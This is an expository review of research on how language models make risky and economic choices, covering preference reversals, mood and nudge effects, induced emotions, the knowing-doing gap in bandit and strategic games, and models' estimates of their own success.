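| Chose riskier, priced safer higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Forced minimum | 34.2% | 27.1% |

More reasoning reduced inconsistency in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT. Much of the improvement came from less random variation between runs, as the gap between the total and the forced minimum shrank from 14.2 to 3.6 points. The forced minimum, which reflects systematic disagreement, fell by only 7.1 points, and most of it remained.

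The models could compare gambles when one was clearly better than the other. In the eight extra pairs of this kind, their choices and prices seldom disagreed. They disagreed more often when one gamble had the better odds and the other had the bigger prize.

The experiment's write-up illustrates this with a business that has two sales leads, one with an 80% chance of a $300 job and the other with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. A model recommends calling the first lead today, but in another session it puts a higher price on the second. The write-up mistakenly describes the leads as equal in expected value. The first is worth 0.80 × $300 = $240 and the second 0.20 × $1,400 = $280. Pricing the second lead higher is therefore consistent with expected value, but recommending the first is not consistent with it if the business can pursue only one. If the business can call both, starting with the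 likelier one may not reduce its expected earnings, so the two answers need not conflict.

A model could produce this pattern by pricing gambles at their expected value and choosing between them by their chance of success. "It is more likely to work" is an easy reason to give for a choice, while a question about dollars draws attention to the size of the prize. Psychologists have offered a similar explanation for people. The experiment did not test whether this explanation holds for models, which may instead have learned the pattern from published examples of preference reversals.

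### Ties and noise

Some of the measured inconsistency may not be a fault. Several pairs had nearly equal expected values, and the scoring treated prices within 25 cents of each other as tied, counting half of each tie in favour of the riskier gamble. If a model priced both gambles in such a pair at their expected value and always chose the safer one, its inconsistency rate and forced minimum would both be 50%. But choosing the safer of two equally valuable gambles is a reasonable way to break a tie. We cannot tell from the averages how many reversals were of this kind.

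Prices may also vary more than choices do. Suppose a model steadily prefers the safer gamble and chooses it 90% of the time, but its pricing is erratic and it prices that gamble higher only 60% of the time. The forced minimum is 30%, even though the model's preference never changed.

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) develops tests for this problem in people. In its basic model, someone with a stable preference can make errors in both tasks, but the share of choices and the share of prices favouring the safer gamble must fall on the same side of 50%. The 90% and 60% in the last example pass this test, but the 80% and 35% in the earlier example fall on opposite sides, so random error of this sort could not explain them. Applying the test to each model and each pair of gambles would better show how many reversals are real.

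O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 747 experiments on people and found that stable preferences, combined with noise and differences between individuals, could account for 80% to 90% of them. But when they used data linking each person's choices to the same person's prices, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. This second result relies on stronger assumptions about the noise. Choices were more cautious than prices in only about half of the groups. The human reversal is therefore less uniform than the classic experiments suggested, so a model with the same reversal may not be copying a universal human habit.

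### Why both results can hold

Reasoning models scored close to 1 against expected value in Ge and colleagues' study, while models at their highest reasoning settings contradicted themselves about 31% of the time in the pricing study. These findings are compatible, mainly because Ge and colleagues never asked for prices. A model can make the same choice regardless of the order of the options and still put a higher price on the option it rejected.

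The gambles also differed. In two of Ge and colleagues' three pairs, the better option had a much higher expected value. The pricing experiment used pairs with nearly equal expected values or modest differences, so a slight preference for safety could decide the choice. Mikaelson and colleagues' results for newer models do not settle the matter either, because their study inferred each model's point of indifference from its choices instead of asking it to state a price.

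A model may calculate an expected value and then not use it as a price. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) examines the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. Each possible length of the game adds the same amount to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Even when the prompt told models to calculate the expected value first, 23 of 28 answers gave a finite price, with a median of $10 or $20 depending on the randomness setting. A low price is sensible, since nobody could pay an infinite prize, but these finite prices did not come from the calculation.

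### Preferences and beliefs

Choosing well requires sound probabilities and a sound way of acting on them. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested these separately by putting six classic psychology questions about preferences and ten about beliefs to 12 conversational models from 2022 to 2024. The paper counted an answer as rational if it followed expected utility theory or the laws of probability, and as human-like if it repeated the usual human mistake.

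The large models were much better at the questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, but mostly human-like answers to five of the six questions about preferences. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were mostly rational on eight of the ten. None of the four leading models committed the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely.

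Compared with their predecessors, the newer large models were about 41 percentage points more likely to answer a belief question rationally and 23 points less likely to answer a preference question rationally. Bini and colleagues suggest, without having tested either explanation, that more data and computing power improved the answers to belief questions, while training on human feedback made the models' preferences more like people's. The later OpenAI models in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests moved towards expected value, so the trend in preferences may not have lasted.

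Some of the human-like answers do not lower the average payoff. In one question, the model receives $1,000 and then chooses between a certain $500 and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the matching question, it receives $2,000 and then chooses between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Every option leaves it with $1,500 on average. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always took the certain amount in the first question and gambled in the second. These choices are inconsistent only for someone who cares about final wealth and dislikes risk. Belief questions usually have an answer that a model can calculate, which may partly explain why the models did better on them.

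The strong results on beliefs may not extend far beyond textbook questions. Bini and colleagues also showed some of the models charts of a random series and asked them to forecast it. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged quite accurately how much of each value would carry over to the next, but they overestimated how much would remain five steps later. Telling them what kind of process had generated the series made their one-step forecasts worse.

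Bini and colleagues then tried to correct the models' answers with instructions. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by about 4 points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. Telling it to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share on preference questions by about 4 points.

More detailed instructions did not help. On three questions about gambles, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for working out each option's expected utility. Rational answers fell by about 10 points compared with the simple instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. A summary of common human mistakes, with an instruction to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded the models. The summary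 may also have led the models to imitate the mistakes it described.

The answer format may have made the four-step procedure less useful. The standard prompt asked for the choice first, followed by a confidence level and an explanation of fewer than 50 words. If the researchers kept this format, the models had to choose before they could write out any of the four steps. The procedure also gave no figures for the utilities, so a model had to make them up and could choose numbers that supported the option it already favoured.

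## Choosing a stock or a bond after an irrelevant picture

Bini and colleagues tested beliefs and preferences with separate questions. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, tested both in one task, so we can compare each choice with a probability the same model had stated. The experiment used eight OpenAI models: GPT-4o and its mini version, and three sizes each of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 models date from March 2026.

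Each model completed 100 blocks of six trials, for 800 blocks and 4,800 choices in total. In every trial, it chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. The stock was either good, with a 75% chance of paying $10, or bad, with a 25% chance. Both types were equally likely at the start of a block, and the type stayed the same for all six trials. The model was not told the type, but the results gave evidence about it.

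Before each choice, the model received a picture, such as a smiling basketball player or a murder scene, and described the memories the picture evoked. After answering "stock" or "bond", it was told what the stock had paid, whichever asset it had chosen, and estimated the probability that the stock was good. According to the instructions, the pictures were unrelated to the investment. Ten volunteers had rated the mood of each of the 691 pictures from −2 to +2.

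### Why a probably good stock can be a bad buy

Let p be the probability that the stock is good. A good stock is worth 0.75 × $10 − 0.25 × $10 = $5 on average, and a bad one is worth −$5. Weighting these two values by their probabilities gives the stock's expected value:

5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5

The bond pays 3, so the stock is better only when 10p − 5 is more than 3, which means p must be above the break-even probability of 0.8.

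A model can work out p from the stock's record. After n results, of which k were wins, the correct probability is 1 / (1 + 3^(n − 2k)). Each win triples the odds that the stock is good and each loss divides them by three, so only the difference between wins and losses matters:

| Wins minus losses | Probability of a good stock | Stock's expected value | Advantage over the bond |
|---|---|---|---|
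| −1 | 0.25 | −$2.50 | −$5.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | $0 | −$3.00 |
| +1 | 0.75 | $2.50 | −$0.50 |
| +2 | 0.90 | $4.00 | +$1.00 |
| +3 | 0.96 | $4.64 | +$1.64 |

When the stock has one more win than losses, it is good with probability 0.75. "This is probably a good stock" is then true and sounds like a reason to buy, but the bond pays 50 cents more on average. The sentence is true whenever the probability is above 0.5, but the stock pays more on average only when the probability is above 0.8.

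The best policy is to take the bond until wins outnumber losses by at least two, so the third trial is the earliest in which to buy the stock. Under this policy, the stock is bought an average of 1.25 times per block, or in 21% of trials, but the models bought it in 46%.

### What the pictures changed

The models chose the stock in just under 40% of trials after the gloomiest pictures and in about 52% after the most cheerful. Zheng estimates the effect at 16.8 percentage points, using a regression that controls for the model's previous choice, stated belief, confidence and earnings. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups by mood, found that stock choice rose by 1.68 points per group, and multiplied by ten. The lowest and highest groups are only nine steps apart, so about 15 points would be a more accurate estimate of the difference between them.

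The stated beliefs averaged 0.49, compared with a correct average of 0.50, and rose by 0.03 percentage points per group of pictures, an increase indistinguishable from zero.

The models bought the stock too often whichever picture they saw, and the picture also changed how often they bought it. They still bought it too often when Zheng renamed the assets "Asset 1" and "Asset 2", asked for the probability before the choice, or removed the pictures, and when the prompt told them to "use your stated probability as the only input to the investment choice".

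But that instruction does not specify how to use the probability. A model that buys whenever p is above 0.5 is following it. The prompts also included no question about the stock's expected value or the cutoff. The experiment therefore shows that the models had the correct probability that the stock was good, but not that they had worked out that the bond was worth more. This is a weaker form of the knowing-doing gap than calculating both expected values correctly and picking the option with the lower one.

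Zheng found that models with the same stated belief bought more often after cheerful pictures than after gloomy ones, especially when the belief was in the middle of the range. Using the wrong cutoff cannot explain this difference, because a model with a fixed cutoff of 0.5 would buy too often, but equally often after both kinds of picture.

The timing of the questions may exaggerate the contrast between choices and beliefs. In the main experiment, the choice came soon after the picture, while the probability question came after the stock's result. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the picture, it rose by 0.38 points per group, or 3.8 points on the scale where the effect on choices is 16.8. In the main experiment, a one-point rise in stated belief went with a rise of about one point in stock choice, so a shift in belief of this size could account for roughly a quarter of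 the pictures' effect on choices.

The models would have earned more by applying the 0.8 cutoff to their own stated beliefs, and the shortfall grew over the six trials. They might also have earned more by always choosing the bond. Their running earnings averaged $9.43, including small bonuses for accurate probabilities, while always choosing the bond would have averaged $10.50 without any bonuses.

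The pictures affected the newer models much less. On Zheng's ten-group scale, they moved stock choice by about 24 points in the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but by only about 3 in the GPT-5.4 models. The GPT-5.4 models still earned less than they could have by acting on their beliefs, but their shortfall was smaller than that of the older models. In smaller runs, two other older models, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, also chose the stock more often after cheerful pictures.

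The pictures also had a larger effect when a model was less confident in its probability. Stock choice rose by about 3 points per group of pictures when confidence was in the lowest quarter, compared with about 1 point otherwise.

### From a picture to a purchase

This experiment does not directly test persuasive reasons, because the pictures are not arguments for either investment. But the models wrote some text after seeing the picture and before choosing. In one example, a picture of a joyful man beside a pile of money led a model to mention the strong past performance of Apple shares, and it chose the stock. In another, a picture of two basketball stars crying led a model to mention a lost championship, and it chose the bond.

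Zheng compared responses to the same picture and found that models were more likely to buy when they described more positive memories. When Zheng controlled for the tone of these memories, the picture's mood no longer had a clear effect. This suggests that the pictures influenced the decisions through the text they prompted. The evidence is not conclusive, because Zheng did not assign the memories at random, and the link between tone and buying was clear for cheerful pictures but not for gloomy ones.

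Pictures unrelated to money also affected choices. Sports pictures moved choices by 1.9 points per group, close to the 2.2 points for pictures of financial markets. The estimate for pictures related to terrorism was higher, at 3.1 points, although Zheng describes the financial pictures as the most influential.

### Could the purchases have been sensible?

Risk aversion can justify many choices with a lower expected value, but not buying this stock below the cutoff. At p = 0.75, the stock pays less than the bond on average and has a 37.5% chance of losing $10. A cautious investor would want p well above 0.8 before buying. Someone who enjoys risk might buy at a lower p, but a stable taste for risk would have the same effect after a gloomy picture as after a cheerful one.

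Caution could justify taking the bond at p = 0.9, where the stock is worth $1 more than the bond on average but loses $10 in 30% of cases.

In Zheng's experiment, buying the stock provided no extra information that could justify the risk. The model was shown the stock's result even when it took the bond, and it was told this in advance. The choice was therefore unlike trying a new restaurant, where finding out whether to go back can be worth the risk of a bad meal.

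The answer format may explain some of the mistakes. A model that did not reason privately before answering could not write out the calculation of 10p − 5, because the prompt demanded a one-word answer. Its probability estimates were accurate even though it also had to give them as bare numbers. But choosing correctly also requires using the probability to calculate the stock's value. A model that skips this step may choose based on whether the stock is probably good, or on the tone of the preceding text. None of Zheng's variations allowed a longer answer to the investment question, so the experiment cannot show how much the format mattered.

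A separate test in the same paper supports the idea that the problem is partly difficulty with the calculation. In this test, which repeats an experiment by the economist Ryan Oprea, a model values a set of 100 boxes of money. For example, 90 boxes might contain $25 and the other 10 might be empty. In the lottery version, the model receives the contents of one box chosen at random. In the other version, it receives the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 with no risk.

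GPT-4o made similar errors in both versions, tending to overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones. The second version involves no risk, so an attitude to risk could not explain the errors there. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the errors, and the reasoning model o1 came close to the expected value in both versions.

### Training on cheerful and gloomy text

Zheng also varied the mood of the training data instead of the picture, using supervised fine-tuning to make four versions of GPT-4o mini. Zheng trained two on thousands of invented financial news items, one on only positive items and the other on only negative ones, and two on invented restaurant reviews divided the same way. Each version then played the investment game with a news item or a review in place of the picture.

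The version trained on cheerful news bought the stock in 59% of trials, compared with 34% for the version trained on gloomy news. With restaurant reviews, which are unrelated to investment, the figures were 51% for the cheerful version and 42% for the gloomy one. Unlike the pictures, the cheerful reviews also raised the stated probability that the stock was good, so some of that difference may have come from a change in the model's beliefs about the stock.

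The training seems to have changed how much risk the models take in general, which is not always harmful. In another task, the model could bet any part of its money on a gamble with a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the amount bet and a 67% chance of losing the bet. Each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral player would bet everything. The cheerful-news version bet 6.92 on average and the gloomy-news version 3.45. Here the cheerful training moved the model closer to the bet that maximizes expected value, although in the investment game it made the model buy a stock more often when the stock was usually the worse option.

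The effect of training on persuasive reasons is easier to see in a task with real headlines from 2024. The models had to classify each headline as good or bad for a company's share price and explain why in one sentence. One headline reported that Johnson & Johnson would buy the company V-Wave for $600 million upfront. The cheerful-news version labeled this good because the purchase would bring in revenue and strengthen the firm's position, while the gloomy-news version labeled it bad because the high price might strain the firm's cash flow.

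Both explanations are plausible, but neither includes an estimate of how likely the benefit or the problem is or how much it would matter. Each version also gave its answer before its explanation, so the explanation may only have justified an answer that training had already biased. The two news-trained versions disagreed less often when a headline contained more digits. Zheng suggests that precise figures leave less room for interpretation.

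### Telling a model to be afraid

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions more directly. Their main model, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B, chose between a sure amount and a gamble. When no emotion was induced, it followed expected value closely, switching to the gamble almost as soon as the gamble was worth more.

The researchers then used prompts that told the model to act as though it felt an emotion. With fear, it almost never gambled, however good the gamble was. With anger, it gambled more often, even when the sure amount was worth more. These effects are larger than those of Zheng's pictures, but less surprising, because the model was told to act afraid or angry. In the paper's example, the model chooses between a certain $5 and a 10% chance of $100, which has an expected value of $10. It correctly calculates that the gamble is worth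 more, but avoids it "since the user wants me to show fear".

Tak and colleagues also induced emotion without such a prompt, by adding a pattern associated with fear to the model's internal activations as it wrote. The effect was smaller and more gradual. The model became more cautious but still gambled more often as the payoffs improved, as a frightened person might. But some of the change may have been confusion. In a transcript from a larger Qwen3 model with strong added fear, the model describes itself as shaking and repeatedly loses track of the question.

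Reasoning made the models in this study more consistent, but it also made them more responsive to induced emotion. This seems to conflict with Zheng's finding that the newer and more capable models were less affected by mood. The instructions may explain the difference. Zheng told models that the pictures were irrelevant, while Tak and colleagues told them to adopt the emotion. A model that follows instructions better would be less affected in Zheng's experiment and more affected in Tak and colleagues'. Neither study tested this by giving the same model both kinds of instruction.

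### Defaults, suggestions and cheaper information

The layout of a choice can also influence a decision. A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers people towards one without removing the others, such as a pre-ticked box. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, compared 14 models with people in a game designed to measure the effect of nudges. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

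In the game, a player picks one of several baskets with hidden contents. Each basket holds between 0 and 10 of each kind of prize, and one of each kind is worth 30 points in total. Before picking, the player can spend points, usually 2 at a time, to find out how many of one kind of prize a basket holds. Picking at random earns 150 points on average, and the best strategy earns about 184.

One nudge offered the basket with the most prizes, regardless of what each was worth, as a default that the player could accept or decline. People picked this basket 51% of the time when it had no label and 88% when it was the default. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini accepted the default every time. The stronger reasoning models, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, accepted it about as often as people did.

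Always accepting the default was reasonable in this part of the game, because a basket with many prizes is usually a good one. An earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), reports that models that accepted every default earned about 180 points on average, while people earned 175. GPT-4o mini earned only 143 points when it had to search for itself. Cherep and colleagues point out that a model can therefore earn a good score with a poor method.

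Another nudge suggested a basket at random and revealed its largest entry for free. When the suggestion came at the start, people chose that basket 35% of the time, and eight of the models chose it significantly more often. When it came after a first choice, people switched to it 25% of the time. Many models switched 42% to 77% of the time, but o3-mini switched only 7% of the time, although it had followed early suggestions more often than people did. This difference is hard to justify because the timing does not affect the value of a random suggestion.

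Following a suggestion could still be reasonable. In one example from the earlier version, the prompt recommends a basket because it has eight A prizes. Each is worth 19 points, so those prizes alone are worth 152 points, more than the average basket. With suggestions, most models earned less than people, but many of them also earned less without any, so their low scores do not show how much the suggestions reduced their earnings.

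The researchers also reduced the points deducted for uncovering one row of the table from 3 to 1. When that row did not contain the most valuable prize, people started with it 57% of the time, while eight models each did so 83% to 100% of the time. The smaller deduction is a reason to look there, but these models gave it more weight than people did.

More reasoning usually helped. GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults at its minimal reasoning setting and fewer at higher settings, and at the medium setting it accepted them less often than people did. But in the default game, the low setting cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimal one, and the medium setting over 100 times as much. More reasoning also didn't help Gemini 2.5 Pro, which relied more on the cheaper row when it had a larger reasoning budget.

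In *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026), Cherep says that people often confuse nudges with attacks. A developer may be able to detect and remove malicious text, but every shop has to list its products in some order, and many forms need a default.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), from the same group, tested this in a realistic online shop. According to the MIT Media Lab, more than 80,000 experiments on 17 models showed that their choices depended heavily on product order, ratings, prices and nudges, while people were far less sensitive to all four. Ratings and prices are good reasons to choose a product, so only the effects of order and nudges clearly point to a problem. The models also treated a shopper's stated preferences, such as a tight budget, almost as strict rules. This resembles Chun and Elkins's finding that emotional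 stories hardly changed decisions when a rule determined the answer. Zheng gave the models no such rule, only the payoffs, from which they had to work out the 0.8 cutoff.

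## Models that calculate the best option and pick another

In the stock-and-bond experiment, Zheng never asked the models what the stock was worth. In a stricter test, a model writes out a score for every option and then chooses. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* on Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. The model usually wrote scores that pointed to the right option and then usually picked another, a clear case of the knowing-doing gap.

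### Why a little-tried option can score highest

The test was a bandit task, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards are fixed but unknown. The model had 50 presses to collect as much reward as it could from a set of coloured buttons, each of which gave a random amount around its own average. A player who always presses the button with the best record so far may miss a better one, because a button that gave low rewards on its only two presses may have done so by chance.

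The upper-confidence-bound score, or UCB, handles this by adding a bonus to the average reward of buttons that the player has seldom pressed:

score = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far, n is the number of presses of that button, and ln is the natural logarithm. After 20 presses, the scores might look like this:

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
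|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 12 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Blue | 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Green | 2 | 0.40 | 1.73 | 2.13 |

The rule picks green, which has the lowest average. Green's bonus shrinks with each press, so if its rewards stay low, another button soon has the highest score. A button with no presses has an infinite score, so the rule picks every button once before it repeats any.

A UCB score differs from an expected value because it also gives an option credit for the information gained by choosing it. Red is the best guess for the next press alone, but green scores higher because pressing it provides information that can raise the total over the remaining presses. On the last press, that information is of no use. A player who presses red is therefore not necessarily giving up money on that press. But if the player has been instructed to follow the scores and has just calculated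 them, it contradicts its own calculation by pressing red.

### What Gemma calculated and what it pressed

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, the largest of the three models they used, to write down the UCB rule, calculate the score of every button and act on the results. The model played 64 games of 50 presses each. The researchers recalculated the scores from the record of each game. They counted a written calculation as correct if it gave the same button the highest score, even if the numbers were wrong, because the model struggled with logarithms and square roots.

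By this standard, 87% of the calculations were correct according to the main text, or 89% according to the appendix. After a correct calculation, the model pressed the best-scoring button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases (64% according to the paper's introduction), it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. When that button was not the best overall, the best was one the model had never pressed, so the most common failure was not trying a new button.

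In one such answer printed in the paper, Gemma had pressed blue four times, green seven times and the other buttons never. It gave blue a score of about 1.17, green about 1.47 and the rest infinity. It then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green, explaining that the score was "high enough to warrant another try". The rewards it listed actually give about 1.58 for blue and 1.62 for green, but its scores put the buttons in the right order, so the calculation counts as correct under the researchers' definition.

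The explanation sounds reasonable because green had given high rewards, but an infinite score is larger than any finite one. Gemma made the mistake when it wrote down which score was largest, and it then pressed the button with that score. We cannot tell whether the explanation influenced the choice. Gemma also kept returning to buttons that had given high rewards when it wasn't asked for UCB scores. With ten buttons, the 27B model tried only about 65% of them in 50 presses, so it may have pressed green regardless of what it wrote.

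In another experiment, Schmied and colleagues made the models press every button once at the start. The 27B model then did almost as well as the UCB rule, which suggests that its trouble was mainly with untried buttons and not with calculated scores in general.

### What reinforcement learning changed

The researchers also trained the two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that earn more reward. The models wrote their own short reasoning, pressed a button and received the game's payoff, with a penalty if they named no valid button. The training included no instruction to use UCB.

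Both models then came closer to earning what the best button would have earned. The share of the ten buttons that the 2B model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. The model also copied its own history less. When the record repeated one button up to ten times, it chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, although the share remained high after longer runs of repeats. Adding a reward of 1 for each new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

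Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap only in the untrained 27B model and report no UCB test of a trained model. Their results show that training made small models explore more, but not that it made a model act on a calculation it had written.

Supervised fine-tuning on games played using the UCB rule worked even better. Models trained this way performed about as well as the rule, whether or not the training examples included the written calculation.

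### The gap in later tests

Gemma 2 was a small model and already fairly old in April 2025. In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with three buttons on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also tested a version of it that they had trained to draft a plan before searching scientific papers for an answer. The original model reasoned correctly in 13.7% of steps and acted on that reasoning in 41.6% of those. For the trained version, the figures were 16.5% and 50.3%.

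Both models did worse at the calculation than random guessing, which would identify the best of three buttons a third of the time. Their main problem was therefore identifying the best button, rather than choosing it once they had, although Wang and colleagues interpret the results as a narrower gap. The second pair of percentages also comes from only about 440 and 530 steps, drawn from 64 games per model.

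*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the gap persisted after Gemma. It tested systems on choosing the next action in a task and, separately, on factual questions about the same situation. For every strong system, including a reasoning model, the largest source of error was choosing wrongly despite getting the facts right. Such errors may still have been rare, because a system that seldom misreads a situation will make most of its mistakes when choosing what to do. Some systems chose wrongly because they failed to combine the facts, others because they followed irrelevant cues, and others because they picked the wrong intermediate goal. Of these causes, only following irrelevant cues seems much like being swayed by a persuasive but empty reason.

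*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that act through tools, uses the term slightly differently, to describe a model that writes a correct algorithm but cannot carry it out. The survey's remedy is to run the algorithm in an external program. This would have corrected Gemma's square roots, but Gemma could still have picked a lower-scoring option unless the program also made the choice. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) uses an inventory task to measure how much a failure costs, which neither use of the term covers.

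### Beliefs measured inside the model

Models often choose without writing out a calculation. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, therefore looked for beliefs in the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They distinguished between two causes of bad play: a model may form a poor belief from what it has observed, or it may have a good belief and still choose badly.

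They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, mainly on a simple repeated game. In each round, both players choose A or B at the same time. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from earlier rounds. Suppose A pays the model 4 points if the opponent plays A and 9 if the opponent plays B, while B pays 8 and 4. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, the expected values are:

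- A: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5
- B: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8

B is the better choice whenever the opponent plays A more than about 56% of the time.

The researchers measured the model's beliefs by asking for its estimate and by training a probe, a simple linear formula that predicts the hidden fact from the model's activations just before it answers. The probe was more accurate than the stated estimate in four of five comparisons across three games (this one, a poker game, and a word game with a hidden impostor). The exception was guessing a secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder probe.

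The models' beliefs matched their observations less closely as the inference got harder. When the model only had to match the opponent's record to one of two known strategies, the probes identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time in the larger models. When each type had one strategy for blue rounds and another for red rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. Beliefs also responded less to new evidence as a game went on.

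Sobotka and colleagues tested whether models act on their beliefs by calculating which action had the higher expected value under the measured belief. Always taking that action would have done better than the model's own play in about 95% of games. That figure includes trivial gains, because a model that gives the better action a 98% probability still scores slightly less than one that always takes it. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice, and acting on the measured belief would have recovered 96.2% of the remainder. The pattern held when the researchers counted only each model's most likely action, and when they used the model's stated beliefs instead of those measured by the probe.

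Some of these choices depended on the action's label rather than on any reason for choosing it. Llama often gave the better action a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but a much lower one when it was labeled B. The preference for A remained when the researchers listed B first.

The models also had to answer with a single letter and could not write out the multiplication, so the result is closer to the stock-and-bond experiment than to Gemma's written scores. Caution is a weaker justification for their choices here than in many gambles, though, because the prompt stated that every player wanted to maximise points.

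### Whether the measured belief drives the choice

A probe finds the information that researchers train it to find, but the model may choose on some other basis. If so, the model has not acted against its belief, and the researchers have measured information it didn't use to choose.

Some of the study's results suggest this. The researchers altered the activations along the direction the probe had identified, to mimic a belief that the model faced a different opponent. In the simple game, this moved play towards the expected pattern in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In another version, where the two possible opponents had different payoffs, Llama chose the best reply 94% of the time, even though the opponent's type was hardest to read from its activations in that version. It may have responded directly to the past moves and the payoff table without working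 out the type.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that by "belief" they mean the most accurate estimate that a linear formula can extract at the moment of choice, whether or not the model uses it. If something else drives the choice, the model failed to use accurate information that was available, which they count as one way for choices to diverge from beliefs. They add that the payoff comparison does not alter the activations. It compares what the model could have earned by using the information with what it did earn, and this holds whatever caused the choice. The same shortfall appears with the model's stated beliefs, which are measured without a probe.

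This answers the objection partly by definition, and failing to use information is a lesser fault than believing one thing and doing another. The payoff comparison used the model's belief about the opponent's strategy. A linear formula given only the visible record of the game estimated that strategy almost as well as the probe did, so the probe may show little more than that the model had read the record. The stated beliefs are better evidence of a knowing-doing gap, but they came from a separate prompt, so the model had not written its estimate down when it chose. Adding the probe's estimate to the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

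*The belief-action gap in language model agents* also found that changes in a model's reported beliefs did not consistently explain changes in its preferred action. But when the researchers inserted the opening of the model's reasoning about one decision into another and forced the model to act, its action followed the inserted text. A model's next action may therefore depend more on what it has already written than on the belief it would report if asked.

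A newer model did much better in the simplest games. For GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, acting on its stated beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. Sobotka and colleagues did not report this comparison for the two reasoning models they tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but both showed little preference for particular letters.

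### Acting on an estimate that is too high

A bad result does not prove that a model ignored its own figures. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models contracts to write short Python programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. In a single reply before each task, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined the contract. If p is the chance of success, the expected value of accepting is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars, so the break-even probability is 0.5.

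The researchers used 512 sequences of nine contracts, arranged so that the model could solve half of the tasks. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

Every model overestimated its chances of success. Suppose a model estimates that it has an 80% chance of completing each contract in a set, but can complete only half of them. If each contract earns $1 when completed and loses $1 when failed, the model calculates an expected value of 60 cents per contract. Accepting them all is the right decision given that estimate, but the model earns nothing on average because the estimate is too high.

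To check that this was what happened, Barkan and colleagues looked for the cutoff that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. They fitted a separate cutoff for each level of profit so far, since the odds a cautious decider wants may depend on how much money it has. The cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all of every model's decisions and implied that all the models were risk-averse. The researchers conclude that the models acted more or less rationally on their stated chances, and that overconfidence held their profits down.

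The check is fairly lenient because the researchers fitted and tested the cutoffs on the same decisions. A model that accepts 90% of contracts would score 90% with a cutoff of zero, even if its estimates had no influence on its choices. A model that consistently used a cutoff of 0.8 would also pass, although a risk-neutral decider should use 0.5. The results therefore support the claim that the models' choices followed their estimates, but not that the choices maximised expected value.

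After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half, although its stated chances of success fell only a little and remained too high. Its profits rose because its estimates still distinguished somewhat between tasks it could and could not do, and it now declined more of the doubtful ones. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero.

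The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Barkan and colleagues switched off extended reasoning for the contracts, since a reasoning model could have solved the task before estimating its chances. In a separate test on longer software tasks, they left it on for some models, but those models' estimates were no better than the others'.

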